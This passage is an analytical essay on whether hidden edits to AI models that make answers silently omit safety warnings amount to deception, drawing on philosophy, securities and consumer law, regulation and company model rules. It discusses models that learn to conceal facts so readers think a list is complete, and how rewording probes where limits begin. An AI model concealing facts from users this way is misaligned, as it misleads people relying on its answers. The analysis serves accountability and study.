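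Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, take the goals from the model's prompt. They call an output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, and if a trusting recipient who acted on it would advance those goals. This worked well for their experiments, in which 18 models played simple two-player games with stated rewards, but it has an odd consequence for internal edits. If the system prompt tells the model to hide drug interactions, the false "yes" in version D advances the prompted goals and is deceptive. If a steering vector has the same effect, the prompt contains only the user's questions, so the "yes" advances no goal stated there and is not deceptive under this definition. An editor could therefore keep the output from counting as deceptive by using a steering vector instead of a prompt.

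### Gone, blocked or withheld

Premise 3, that the model neither knows nor intends anything relevant, depends on what the edit did. The edit could have done at least three different things, and the reader would see the same three points in each case.

A change to the weights may have erased the link between the medicine and bleeding, or an ablation may have removed it everywhere that later layers could use it. The model then has nothing to disclose, like the letting agent who had never heard of the brothel, so any responsibility lies with the editor, and perhaps with the company that did not check her work.

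The edit may stop the warning from becoming likely output even though some activations still represent the interaction. A distinction from Devlin's trial judgment in *Armstrong v Strain* fits this case. A man may know a fact in the sense that he has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain", or in the narrower sense that he is fully conscious of it, and deceit requires the narrower kind of knowledge. A blocked model has at most the pigeon-holed kind. It also cannot give the warning, so the editor remains responsible. She has less excuse than if the edit had removed the content, because the model would have warned the reader if she had not prevented it.

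Finally, the content may be available, and the model may go along with leaving it out. Training can produce this. Russinovich's models learned to hide marked passages, which a model can do reliably only if it can recognise what it is supposed to hide. If such a model uses the fact about bleeding to write around it, and does so because readers will then think the list is complete, Ward's definition applies to the model itself. The editor doesn't escape, since she is now like an owner who has authorised the false statement. But the model's developer also has something to answer for, having built a model that cooperates. A model in this state could instead have refused or added a notice, and the developer could have trained it to do so. (Whether models can notice an edit at all is a matter for experiment.)

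These states are hard to tell apart by questioning the model. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. To find out what a model considers false, the paper compares its answers to a simple question and a harder, related one. If the model gets only the simple one right, it has contradicted its apparent belief, while getting both wrong looks like an honest mistake. An edit that suppresses the interaction in both answers would therefore make a blocked model look honestly mistaken. An edit that acts only on the harder question would make the model look deceptive, although the editor caused the inconsistency. Because inconsistency could also come from guessing, a second score measures whether the errors lean systematically in one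 direction, but the edit would produce such a lean too.

### Accidents

Suppose an editor steers a model towards shorter answers, and the warning about blood thinners is among the things lost. Neither the editor nor the model knew this would happen, so no one deceives on the standard definition or on Ward's. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) stresses this distinction between reliability failures and strategic deception, but notes that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

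Tarsney's test gives the opposite result, because the reader's belief changes just as much whether the cause was malice or brevity. It might change less if the answer is noticeably short, since she would then expect it to leave things out. Park's definition supports either answer. Causing false beliefs doesn't help a model give shorter answers, which suggests that the accident isn't deception. But Park and colleagues' examples of deception include a model that repeats common misconceptions because it learned to imitate human text, and causing false beliefs doesn't help it imitate either. By the same reasoning, omissions caused by optimising for brevity may also count as deception.

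If users report the missing warning and the editor leaves the edit running without a notice, she can no longer call the omission an accident. She may not want to mislead anyone, but she knows what readers are likely to believe and that some of them are wrong. Before she knows this, she can fairly be criticized for negligence, because warnings are among the first things an editor should check after shortening medical answers.

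### General knowledge without the particular fact

An editor who suppresses everything about drug interactions may never have heard of this medicine. She knows what kind of answer the model will give but not the fact that makes it misleading, whereas Strain knew the damaging fact but not what his agent was saying. If deceiving requires her to know that this list is incomplete, she doesn't deceive. If a fifth of medicines have a serious interaction, she should even think that any given list probably omits nothing serious.

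The editor's ignorance of pharmacology does not excuse her, because she still knows that one of the reader's beliefs is false. The reader believes that the model would have mentioned a serious interaction if there were one. That is false for all 1,000 medicines, including the 800 that have no serious interaction. If she wants readers to keep relying on the model in this way, she deceives all of them about its reliability. For about 200 of the medicines, readers also form a false belief about the drug itself, and she has at least been reckless about that. Someone who tears random pages from a hospital's drug manual and rebinds it so that nobody will notice has done much the same thing.

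The problem is harder with companies because their knowledge is spread across many people. One team may apply the edit while another, unaware of it, writes on the website that the assistant gives complete safety information. *Armstrong v Strain* appears to protect the company, since the court refused to find fraud by combining the states of mind of two innocent people. But Lord Justice Singleton remarked that a company can speak only through its agents and officers. If an officer writes something untrue while many of his colleagues know the facts, a court may well find that he didn't believe it or didn't care whether it was true.

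### An operator who doesn't know

Many companies run open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Suppose a small health website downloads a model that someone else has edited to leave out the warning. The website's owner doesn't know about the edit and honestly describes the assistant as she understands it. She is in Skinner's position, and the model may be too, so there may be two innocent parties between the editor and the reader. Their innocence doesn't protect an editor who meant the omission to reach people like the reader, because, according to the Court of Appeal, fraud is still fraud when it passes through an innocent intermediary.

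If the editor had no such readers in mind, there may be no deceiver. She might be a researcher who published the model to study omissions and described the edit on its download page. The website's owner could then have learned of the edit, and may have been negligent in not reading that page. The researcher may also have been careless about where the model would end up. Starace and colleagues propose classifying research on deceptive algorithms by what it could enable rather than by what the researcher intends, with stricter safeguards as the potential harm grows. For high-risk work, they would require researchers to develop detection methods alongside the deceptive mechanism.

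Tarsney proposes transparency rules that would help in some of these cases. His "what prompt?" rule would require all AI-generated content to include its prompt, so readers could see whether someone had told the model to mislead them. This would not reveal the edit here, because the edit is in the weights. His "which bot?" rule would require the content to identify the exact model variant that produced it. A reader or regulator could then trace the three points to the edited version, if whoever edited the model had given that version its own name.

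## When the law treats an omission as deception

Courts and regulators have long dealt with true but incomplete statements, mostly in disputes about shares and consumer goods. Their rules differ, but two questions recur. The first is whether the omission made a statement misleading or, if there was no statement, whether the silent party had a duty to speak. The second is whether the missing fact was material, meaning important enough for its absence to matter.

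American judges have answered both questions most precisely in securities law. That law covers only buying and selling securities, so it doesn't govern an assistant's answer about a medicine, but we can try applying its reasoning to such an answer.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining. Its share price fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued. A regulation called Item 303 requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their results, and Moab argued that violating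 the regulation by staying silent could amount to fraud.

The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. The Court reasoned that a judge must identify a statement before asking what it left out. Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* quotes the definition of a pure omission as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence".

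The U.S. Supreme Court has illustrated the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with the example of a child who eats a whole cake. It is a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and a half-truth if he tells them he had dessert.

Version A, in which the model gives three true points about the medicine and leaves out the blood thinners, is more like the remark about dessert. An even closer example comes from *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), from which the Court took its definition of a half-truth. A seller tells a buyer about two new roads that may be built near a property but doesn't mention a third that may cut through it. As in version A, everything the seller says is true, but the worst item is missing.

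The other versions are easier to classify. In D, the model's "yes, that's everything" is false, so classifying it doesn't require a theory of omissions. Version C, the refusal, is silence. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court wrote that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence, and that silence without a duty to disclose is not misleading under Rule 10b-5. In B, the model makes the same three statements as in A, but its notice keeps them from suggesting that the list is complete.

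*Macquarie* doesn't prove that A is a half-truth, though. The Court expressly declined to decide what counts as a statement under the rule, or when one is misleading as a half-truth. A judge would still have to decide whether listing three precautions in answer to a question about what to know implies that there is no fourth serious one. The answer would probably be different if the user had asked for a single tip.

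Moab and the US government had also argued that investors know about Item 303, and so take a company's silence to mean that it has no bad trends to report. A reader makes the same inference from a model's silence. The Court didn't deny that investors reason this way, but held that Rule 10b-5(b) protects them only if the omission makes an actual statement misleading. An investor can therefore draw a sensible conclusion from silence, be wrong because the company broke the law, and still have no claim under the rule.

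An AI system could also produce a pure omission. Suppose an assistant keeps a list of a user's medicines and alerts her whenever a new prescription conflicts with an old one. Someone then edits the model to suppress alerts about blood thinners. When she receives no alert, she assumes there is no conflict. Under the reasoning in *Macquarie*, she would need to point to something the company had stated, such as a description of the alerts in its advertising.

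Breaking a duty to disclose can create liability even without a misleading statement, but only where the law provides for it. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. The Court contrasted this wording with Rule 10b-5(b), which has no similar language.

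### Omissions in consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC doesn't need to show that the seller intended to mislead anyone. Its use of "deceptive" is therefore closer to what philosophers call misleading, and an edit can meet the FTC's test even if nobody has the state of mind that the standard definition of deceiving requires.

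The FTC wrote that a seller misleads by leaving out information needed to keep a claim, a practice or a "reasonable expectation or belief" from being misleading. This standard is broader than Rule 10b-5(b), because buyers can have an expectation even if the seller has said nothing. But the FTC added that not every omission is deceptive, even when the information would have helped consumers.

The FTC worked out the limits in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of International Harvester Co.*, heat and pressure sometimes built up in the fuel tank, and a sudden release could shoot hot fuel into the air and burn people. The company knew of this "fuel geysering" and began to address it in 1958. It notified its dealers and revised the operating manual in 1963, but did not give owners a full warning until much later.

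The FTC distinguished three situations. A seller can tell a half-truth, stay silent where the silence itself implies something false, or fail to correct a mistaken idea that he did nothing to create. Silence can mislead in the second situation because offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its ordinary use. The FTC called the third a pure omission and declined to treat it as deceptive, partly because buyers can have any number of mistaken ideas about a product, and a seller who fails to correct one may not have done anything deliberate. It assesses pure omissions as *unfair* practices instead. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

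On this analysis, the company had not deceived its customers, because geysering injuries were so rare that the tractors were still fit for use. But the FTC found the company's failure to warn customers unfair, since the injuries were severe and a proper warning would have cost little.

An editor who removes a warning has acted, so they can't claim to be as passive as a seller who leaves a mistake uncorrected. Even if the FTC did not accept that version A is a half-truth, it could consider whether the practice is unfair. The requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury separates A from C quite well, since only the user who receives a refusal has a particular reason to ask a pharmacist. The silent medicine alert would probably belong to the second situation, since selling a tool to warn about conflicts implies that it warns about them.

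Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a trader can mislead consumers without making any statement. A practice is misleading if it omits material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed "transactional decision", and if the omission is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. Courts must consider the medium's limits of space and time, so a short radio advertisement can leave out more than a web page.

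So under Article 7 a court would have to decide what the user's transactional decision was, not whether three points imply a complete list. The directive defines a transactional decision as one about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or about exercising a contractual right. Taking a tablet that one already owns isn't obviously any of these. Buying the medicine is, but the AI company doesn't sell it. It would be easier to base a claim on the user's decision to subscribe to the assistant or to keep paying for it.

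On that approach, the missing information is the existence of the edit, not the medicine's danger when taken with blood thinners. The editor would know about her own edit even if she had never heard of the medicine.

### The total mix

The usual American definition of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries, and the two companies asked their shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document sent to shareholders omitted facts about National's influence over TSC. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

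The Supreme Court thought this standard too easy to meet, since almost anything might be important to someone. Managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important, meaning that the fact would likely have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to her.

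One of the omitted facts was that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court refused to treat this as obviously material because the document already disclosed that National held a 34% stake in TSC and had nominated half of its directors, so shareholders could already see that National had influence.

Version A has no equivalent of those disclosures. Its advice about food, the daily limit and rashes doesn't hint at a danger from blood thinners, so adding the fourth point would change the mix a great deal. An editor might argue, though, that the mix includes the leaflet in the medicine's box, which contains the warning. Securities courts often accept similar arguments, on the theory that professional investors read public documents and market prices soon reflect them. The argument is less convincing when someone asks an assistant because she doesn't want to read the leaflet.

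The EU's Court of Justice was stricter about a similar excuse in a 2015 case against the Hungarian cable company UPC. The company had told a customer the wrong end date for a period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation to that date, and the company billed him for a few extra days. The Court held that the error could be a misleading practice even though it affected only one customer, was unintentional, and concerned something he could have found out himself. The case was about a false statement rather than an omission, so it supports a claim about version D more directly than one about version A.

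The warning about blood thinners is equally important in all four versions, so only the first question, not materiality, distinguishes them. Materiality does distinguish version A from an otherwise identical answer that omits only something trivial, such as the colour of the tablets. It also limits claims about version D, because Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements only of *material* facts. If the model's "yes, that's everything" concealed only the colour of the tablets, it would be false but not actionable.

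### Probability and magnitude

In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company, a test it adopted from an earlier case. The company, Basic, had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, when it was. It then agreed to one, and people who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. The Court rejected the defendants' argument that merger talks are not material until the parties agree on the main terms.

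Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and a merger at $46 has a 10% chance of happening. The expected gain is 10% of $26, or $2.60, which is 13% of the share price. Compare this with a supply contract that is 90% certain and would add 20 cents to the value of each share. Its expected gain is 18 cents, less than 1% of the price. The merger is much less likely but much more important. (The Court called for a balancing of the two factors and set no threshold, so multiplying them is only a way to make the comparison visible.)

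The same arithmetic applies to the medicine. Suppose 5% of the people who ask about it take a blood thinner, and 2% of those who combine the two suffer serious bleeding. One asker in 1,000 would be harmed. If we put the cost of such bleeding at $200,000, the warning is worth $200 per asker on average. Suppose the advice about food gives each asker a 30% chance of avoiding nausea that costs her $20. That advice is worth $6, although it helps 300 times as many people. An editor who kept only the tips that help the most users would drop the bleeding warning, even though it is worth more.

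The average doesn't show how much the warning's value varies between users. It is worth $4,000 to someone who takes blood thinners and nothing to someone who doesn't and never will. Securities law can mostly ignore such differences because shareholders in the same company have roughly the same interest in its value, but users who ask the same question can have very different interests in the answer.

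Medical law has a better test of whether an omission matters. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The chance of grave injury was far smaller, and the doctor feared that women told of the shoulder risk would choose a caesarean. The baby was born severely disabled. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would.

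Under the second half of the *Montgomery* test, the warning about the medicine would be material for any user who had mentioned her blood thinners earlier in the conversation. The editor may have made the edit months before and never have heard of this user. But the company runs a system that has the information and personalises its answers in other ways, so it would be odd to judge the answer as if she were an average user.

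### Side effects without statistical significance

Weak evidence of a danger won't always excuse an editor for omitting it, as *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) shows. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that made up about 70% of its sales. Researchers had told the company of patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and some users had sued. Meanwhile, Matrixx told investors that Zicam was poised for growth and raised its forecasts. When the reports became widely known, the share price fell sharply.

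Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because they were too few to be statistically significant. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, usually less than 5% of the time. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to require this. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so a reasonable investor may too. The Court added that consumers would probably have thought a risk of losing their sense of smell outweighed relief from a cold, especially with many other remedies on sale.

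Not every report of a side effect is material. People who take any widely used drug will sometimes fall ill for unrelated reasons. The Court required something more than the existence of reports, and this could come from their source, content or context. It decided only that the investors had alleged enough for their case to proceed.

The claim also depended on Matrixx's optimistic statements. The Court noted that companies can limit what they have to disclose by limiting what they say to the market. An AI company can do the same by having its assistant decline all questions about drug safety, as in version C. Once the assistant answers such questions, the company will find it much harder to justify leaving out a credible report of serious bleeding just because there are few cases.

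According to *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, the FTC presumes that an omission is material if it significantly involves health, safety or a product's central characteristics, though the company can try to rebut this. That makes deception cases about medicines even easier to prove.

### An omitted coding technique

Outside medicine, the same kind of omission may be immaterial or not misleading. Suppose a developer asks an assistant how to train a model that doesn't fit in her graphics card's memory. The unedited assistant would suggest smaller batches, lower numerical precision and activation checkpointing, which discards some intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. An edit stops the assistant from mentioning checkpointing.

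The developer asked only for a way to solve a problem. If smaller batches solve it, she has what she asked for, and the omission of the other technique has hardly misled her. If neither suggestion is enough, she may conclude from the answer that she needs a bigger machine. The answer is a half-truth only if a reasonable developer would think it covered the main options, which depends on how she worded her question and how the assistant introduced the list.

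The value of the technique also varies. If there is a 40% chance that it would have saved the developer from renting a $5,000 machine, it was worth $2,000 to her. At the same odds, it was worth $8 to a hobbyist who would have spent $20. The FTC's presumption about health doesn't help either of them. A company could also argue that any professional developer should already know a common technique, so its absence didn't change her total mix of information. That argument would fail for a beginner, or for a technique that few people know.

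A claim about the product itself may be simpler, because nobody has to decide what a model's answers imply. Anthropic itself wrote the launch post for Claude Fable 5, which described the other safeguards and left out the hidden one. The post looks much like the list of two roads.

Anthropic's best reply would be that it disclosed the safeguard the same day, on page 13 of the system card. A securities court might well count that page as part of the "total mix" of information, since investors' analysts read long documents. The FTC has been less willing to let a detail elsewhere correct a misleading headline. Anthropic could also argue that the safeguard was immaterial because it affected only 0.03% of traffic. That is probably right for most subscribers, but for a company deciding whether to build its AI research around Fable, the safeguard would probably have been one of the most important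 facts about the product.

### Proving a claim

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. The chatbot had said that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the passenger had reasonably relied on the answer, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

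So a company can't count on the defence that a statement was the model's alone, just as a principal in the innocent-agent cases couldn't always use his agent's honesty as a defence. But the chatbot gave false information about the airline's own fares. Reliance on a general assistant's answer about another company's medicine is easier to dispute, particularly if the interface includes a warning to check important information.

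Professionals have duties that don't depend on what they have already said. US law requires states to ensure that pharmacists offer counselling, including on severe drug interactions, to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A pharmacist who refuses to discuss interactions, as in version C, may therefore break a rule. A general AI assistant has no pharmacist's licence and ordinarily no such duty, so versions B and C carry less legal risk for its developer than for a pharmacist.

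Private claims under Rule 10b-5 also require proof of reliance and of intent or recklessness. *Basic* made reliance easier for investors to prove. In an efficient market, the share price reflects public statements, so a court can presume that anyone who trades at that price relies on them. A model's readers each receive a separate answer instead of trading at a common price, and any of them may have ignored the answer or already known it was incomplete.

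In *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that investors did not need direct proof of reliance when their case mainly concerned a failure to disclose material facts. It is hard to prove reliance on information that was never disclosed. Later courts have often been reluctant to extend this rule to half-truths, which include a statement that investors could have relied on.

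A user would also have to show that the edit changed her answer. Let m again be the chance that the unedited model would have mentioned the interaction, and suppose the edit reduces that chance to zero. The chance that the edit removed the warning from her answer is then m. If m is 95%, she easily meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If she had asked for one tip and m was 30%, she would fail, because the unedited model probably wouldn't have warned her either. To estimate m, she would have to run the unedited model many times on her question, and in practice she would need the company to give her access to it.

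The FTC avoids much of this because it has to show that a practice is *likely* to mislead reasonable consumers, not that a particular reader acted on it. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, the rule best suited to hidden edits. Individuals have to sue under other laws, mostly state ones.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain how its ban on deception applies to AI models. The order focused on state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that the order singled out Colorado's AI law.

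The FTC has proposed a policy statement but does not appear to have adopted a final version. It announced the draft after a 2–0 vote and invited comments until 31 July (FTC, 2026). It published the text in the Federal Register on 7 July as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The FTC writes that steering a system's output contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations may deceive them, even if the company does it to comply with state law (quoted in Compliance Alliance, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). It uses "steering" to mean influencing the output by any method, which would include ablation, changes to the weights and written instructions. A company could avoid deception by making clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers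 requested" or would otherwise expect. The company could not bury this disclosure in its terms of service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposal covers deliberate steering, whatever the motive, but not hallucinations, the false information that models produce by mistake. The proposal would therefore cover a hidden edit that removes drug warnings because lawyers fear errors. As worded, it would also cover Fable's original safeguard, although the FTC's announcement is mainly about ideology.

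The proposal answers the first legal question with its central claim that AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints" (quoted in Sayyed, 2026, comments published by the think tank TechFreedom). If every AI company has made this representation, every undisclosed edit that worsens an answer makes that representation misleading, whether or not a list of three points implies completeness. Sayyed objects that under the 1983 statement, the FTC has to find such a representation rather than assume it. Where an implied meaning isn't evident, the FTC needs outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand it.

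*International Harvester* supports him on the general claim. In that case, the FTC held that offering a product implies that it is basically fit for use, not that it is the best possible. But a user who asks for safety information need only expect that nobody has removed mention of a potentially fatal danger from the answer. The direct test suggested earlier, showing version A to readers, could supply the outside evidence.

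In its proposed policy statement, the FTC says people accept more than 90% of AI outputs without checking them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). This figure suggests that people rely on what an answer contains, but it doesn't measure what they infer when the answer leaves something out.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That is a real danger when the FTC must judge whether a model's account of a political dispute is accurate. The danger is much smaller in the medicine case, where an investigator could compare the edited and unedited answers and check whether the company disclosed the difference.

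Even a final statement would carry less weight than the 1983 one, which summarised decades of decided cases. No cases on hidden changes to AI answers have been decided yet. TechFreedom (2026) pointed out in a March letter that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI appeared to have led to a decision on the merits.

### Complaints against Anthropic

Two class actions from 2026 allege that Anthropic failed to make limits clear, but neither is about content missing from an answer. In *Kahn v. Anthropic, PBC*, filed on 14 June 2026 in a federal court in California, a subscriber alleges that the company's most expensive individual plan gave far less than the advertised 20 times the usage of its Pro plan. Anthropic had emailed Pro users to expect 40–80 hours a week with one model, and users of the top plan to expect 240–480, six times as much. Each group received only its own email,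 so, according to the complaint, no individual user could check the multiplier.

This resembles a hidden edit in that each customer sees only her own result and has nothing to compare it with. But the advertising gave an explicit number, which Kahn alleges he saw and relied on when he upgraded. A reader of version A has no such number. One of the California laws that Kahn uses might still help her, because it doesn't require intent. It covers statements that a company should have known were misleading "by the exercise of reasonable care".

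The other class action is closer to the Fable case. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), Isabelo Pascual complains that Anthropic charged full fees while technical problems weakened its coding tool's reasoning in March and April. Anthropic acknowledged the faults, which were not a deliberate restriction, and the claim is about the fees.

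Lee (2025), in *Consumer Protection Complaint*, alleges undisclosed limits on what Claude will write. The complaint is self-published and addressed to the FTC, and there is no sign that the agency acted on it. No court appears to have ruled on whether a hidden limit on an AI model's answers is deceptive.

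## What counts as telling the reader

A company that removes something from a model's answers can disclose this in several ways, some of which tell readers very little. An honest reader needs to know that the answer has a gap and, ideally, where to look for what is missing. The company may also worry that someone who wants to do harm with the withheld content will treat any notice as a clue.

### From a named gap to nothing

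| Signal | An honest reader learns | Someone seeking prohibited help learns | Does the answer still mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer names the missing subject | What to look up elsewhere | That the company restricts this subject, and perhaps that there is something to find | No |
| The answer says that something is missing | That there is a gap, but not where | That this request set off a limit | Not about being complete |
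| Refusal with a reason code | That a limit blocked the request, and roughly why | That this request set off a limit, and in which category | No, since there is no answer |
| Visible switch to another model | That a weaker model answered | That this request set off a limit | Not about which model did the work |
| General notice in the terms or a system card | That the company alters some answers, if she reads the notice | That hidden limits exist, and on which subjects | Yes, for most readers |
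| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless he tests the answers | Yes |

In the medicine case, naming the subject works best. "I haven't covered interactions with other medicines" tells the reader what to ask a pharmacist, and the editor doesn't have to state the fact. Naming the subject is riskier with some other facts. Suppose a farmer asks how to store three chemicals, and an edit removes the fact that two of them produce a toxic gas when mixed. A notice that named those two would give a poisoner most of the information he wants. The notice could instead say, "I have left out some safety information about storing these together, so please ask your supplier." That is almost as useful to the farmer but much less useful to a poisoner.

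A notice that a weaker model answered doesn't identify any missing fact, but it doesn't need to, because that model answers as well as it can and the reader can judge its answer accordingly. To do so, she has to know what the model's name implies, and "Answered by Opus 4.8" means little to someone who has never compared Opus with Fable.

The general notice is poorly targeted. People who plan to get round a company's limits have a good reason to read page 13 of a system card, where they learn which subjects to disguise. Most ordinary users never open it. Neither group learns which particular requests trigger the limit, which is what ordinary users most need to know and what the company wants to hide from people trying to evade it.

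A notice can reveal that a hidden fact exists and where the limit begins. The first is easier to prevent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a confidential instruction forbids the word "delve" and a user asks whether the model's instructions include that word. The recommended reply is a refusal. The user learns nothing from it, because the model would have refused whatever its instructions contained. A notice on every answer about drug safety reveals just as little about any one medicine. But anyone who keeps rewording a question can still find where the limit begins by seeing which wordings make the notice disappear.

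### OpenAI's rule against lying by omission

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead people, and defines "lying by omission" as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Most of the philosophers discussed earlier would not call this lying, because they think a lie requires a statement. But version A, which makes three points and doesn't mention blood thinners, would clearly break OpenAI's rule if the model knew about the interaction and left it out on purpose.

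OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and the release of confidential information. In the medicine case, this puts C above A and A above D. The ranking is for rare cases in which even a refusal would leak something, because a determined person could guess at a secret one word at a time and see which guess makes the model refuse.

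Some of OpenAI's example replies are less honest than their labels suggest. In one example, a user hoping to confirm a weapon recipe asks whether the model knows of any use for three chemicals mixed in a certain order. The approved reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications", and OpenAI calls this a lie of omission. If the model does know of one, the reply is a false statement, so it is closer to D than to A.

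The rule is strict in ordinary cases. Suppose a developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the Sun is in miles. OpenAI treats a plain answer of 150 million kilometres as a violation, because it misleads the user by not mentioning the conflict. The model should first say that it can't answer in miles, even though the user could already see that the answer wasn't in miles. The reader of version A can see less than this user can.

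However, the rule is only a default, which a developer can override with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company's bot may deflect when a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, but those policies restrict the developer, not the model.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that the version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That summary doesn't mention omissions. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.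 His review concentrates on changes and gives "Do Not Lie" its own heading, so the rule seems to survive, but its wording on omissions may have changed.

Other recent additions point towards more openness. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new principle on personalisation, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without it. Fable's users had to wonder this about the hidden safeguard. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so even a clear rule wouldn't guarantee the behaviour.

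### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) sets a higher standard in some respects. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists being non-deceptive among the parts of honesty that the constitution covers. For Anthropic, this rules out creating a false impression through selective emphasis, so a model that chose three true points in order to hide a fourth would fail.

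Anthropic also says that if Claude does only part of a task, it should make this clear rather than give a worse answer and imply that it is the best it can do. Claude may keep its reasons private as long as it is open about not helping, which Anthropic calls being a "transparent conscientious objector". Version B meets this standard because the model admits to withholding some safety information.

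The constitution also gives businesses that build on Claude less freedom than OpenAI gives its developers. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. A pharmacy could tell Claude not to discuss drug interactions, but Claude would still have to tell users that it couldn't discuss them, and if a user were at risk of fatal bleeding, it would probably have to give at least a basic warning.

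### Rules for the model and rules for the company

Both documents mainly set rules for the model's behavior, and an internal edit can cause a silent omission without the model breaking any of them. OpenAI forbids its models to apply instructions quietly in ways that mislead the user, but a steering vector isn't an instruction. Anthropic forbids Claude to give an intentionally worse answer, but a model that has lost access to a fact isn't leaving it out intentionally. A model also can't disclose an edit it doesn't know about. If the rules apply only to the model, an editor can use a steering vector to cause omissions that she isn't allowed to request in an instruction.

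Some passages bind the company. Anthropic writes that its more specific guidelines for Claude should "never conflict with the constitution" and that it wants the constitution to constrain them. A vector isn't a guideline, but it would be strange if this promise stopped Anthropic from telling Claude to hide something and still let it make Claude unable to reveal it. The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic says it would resolve a conflict by updating the constitution. It could do that by lowering the standard, though users could at least read the change.

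OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says it writes the document, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. This leaves open whether OpenAI must itself follow the rules when it changes a model by means other than training.

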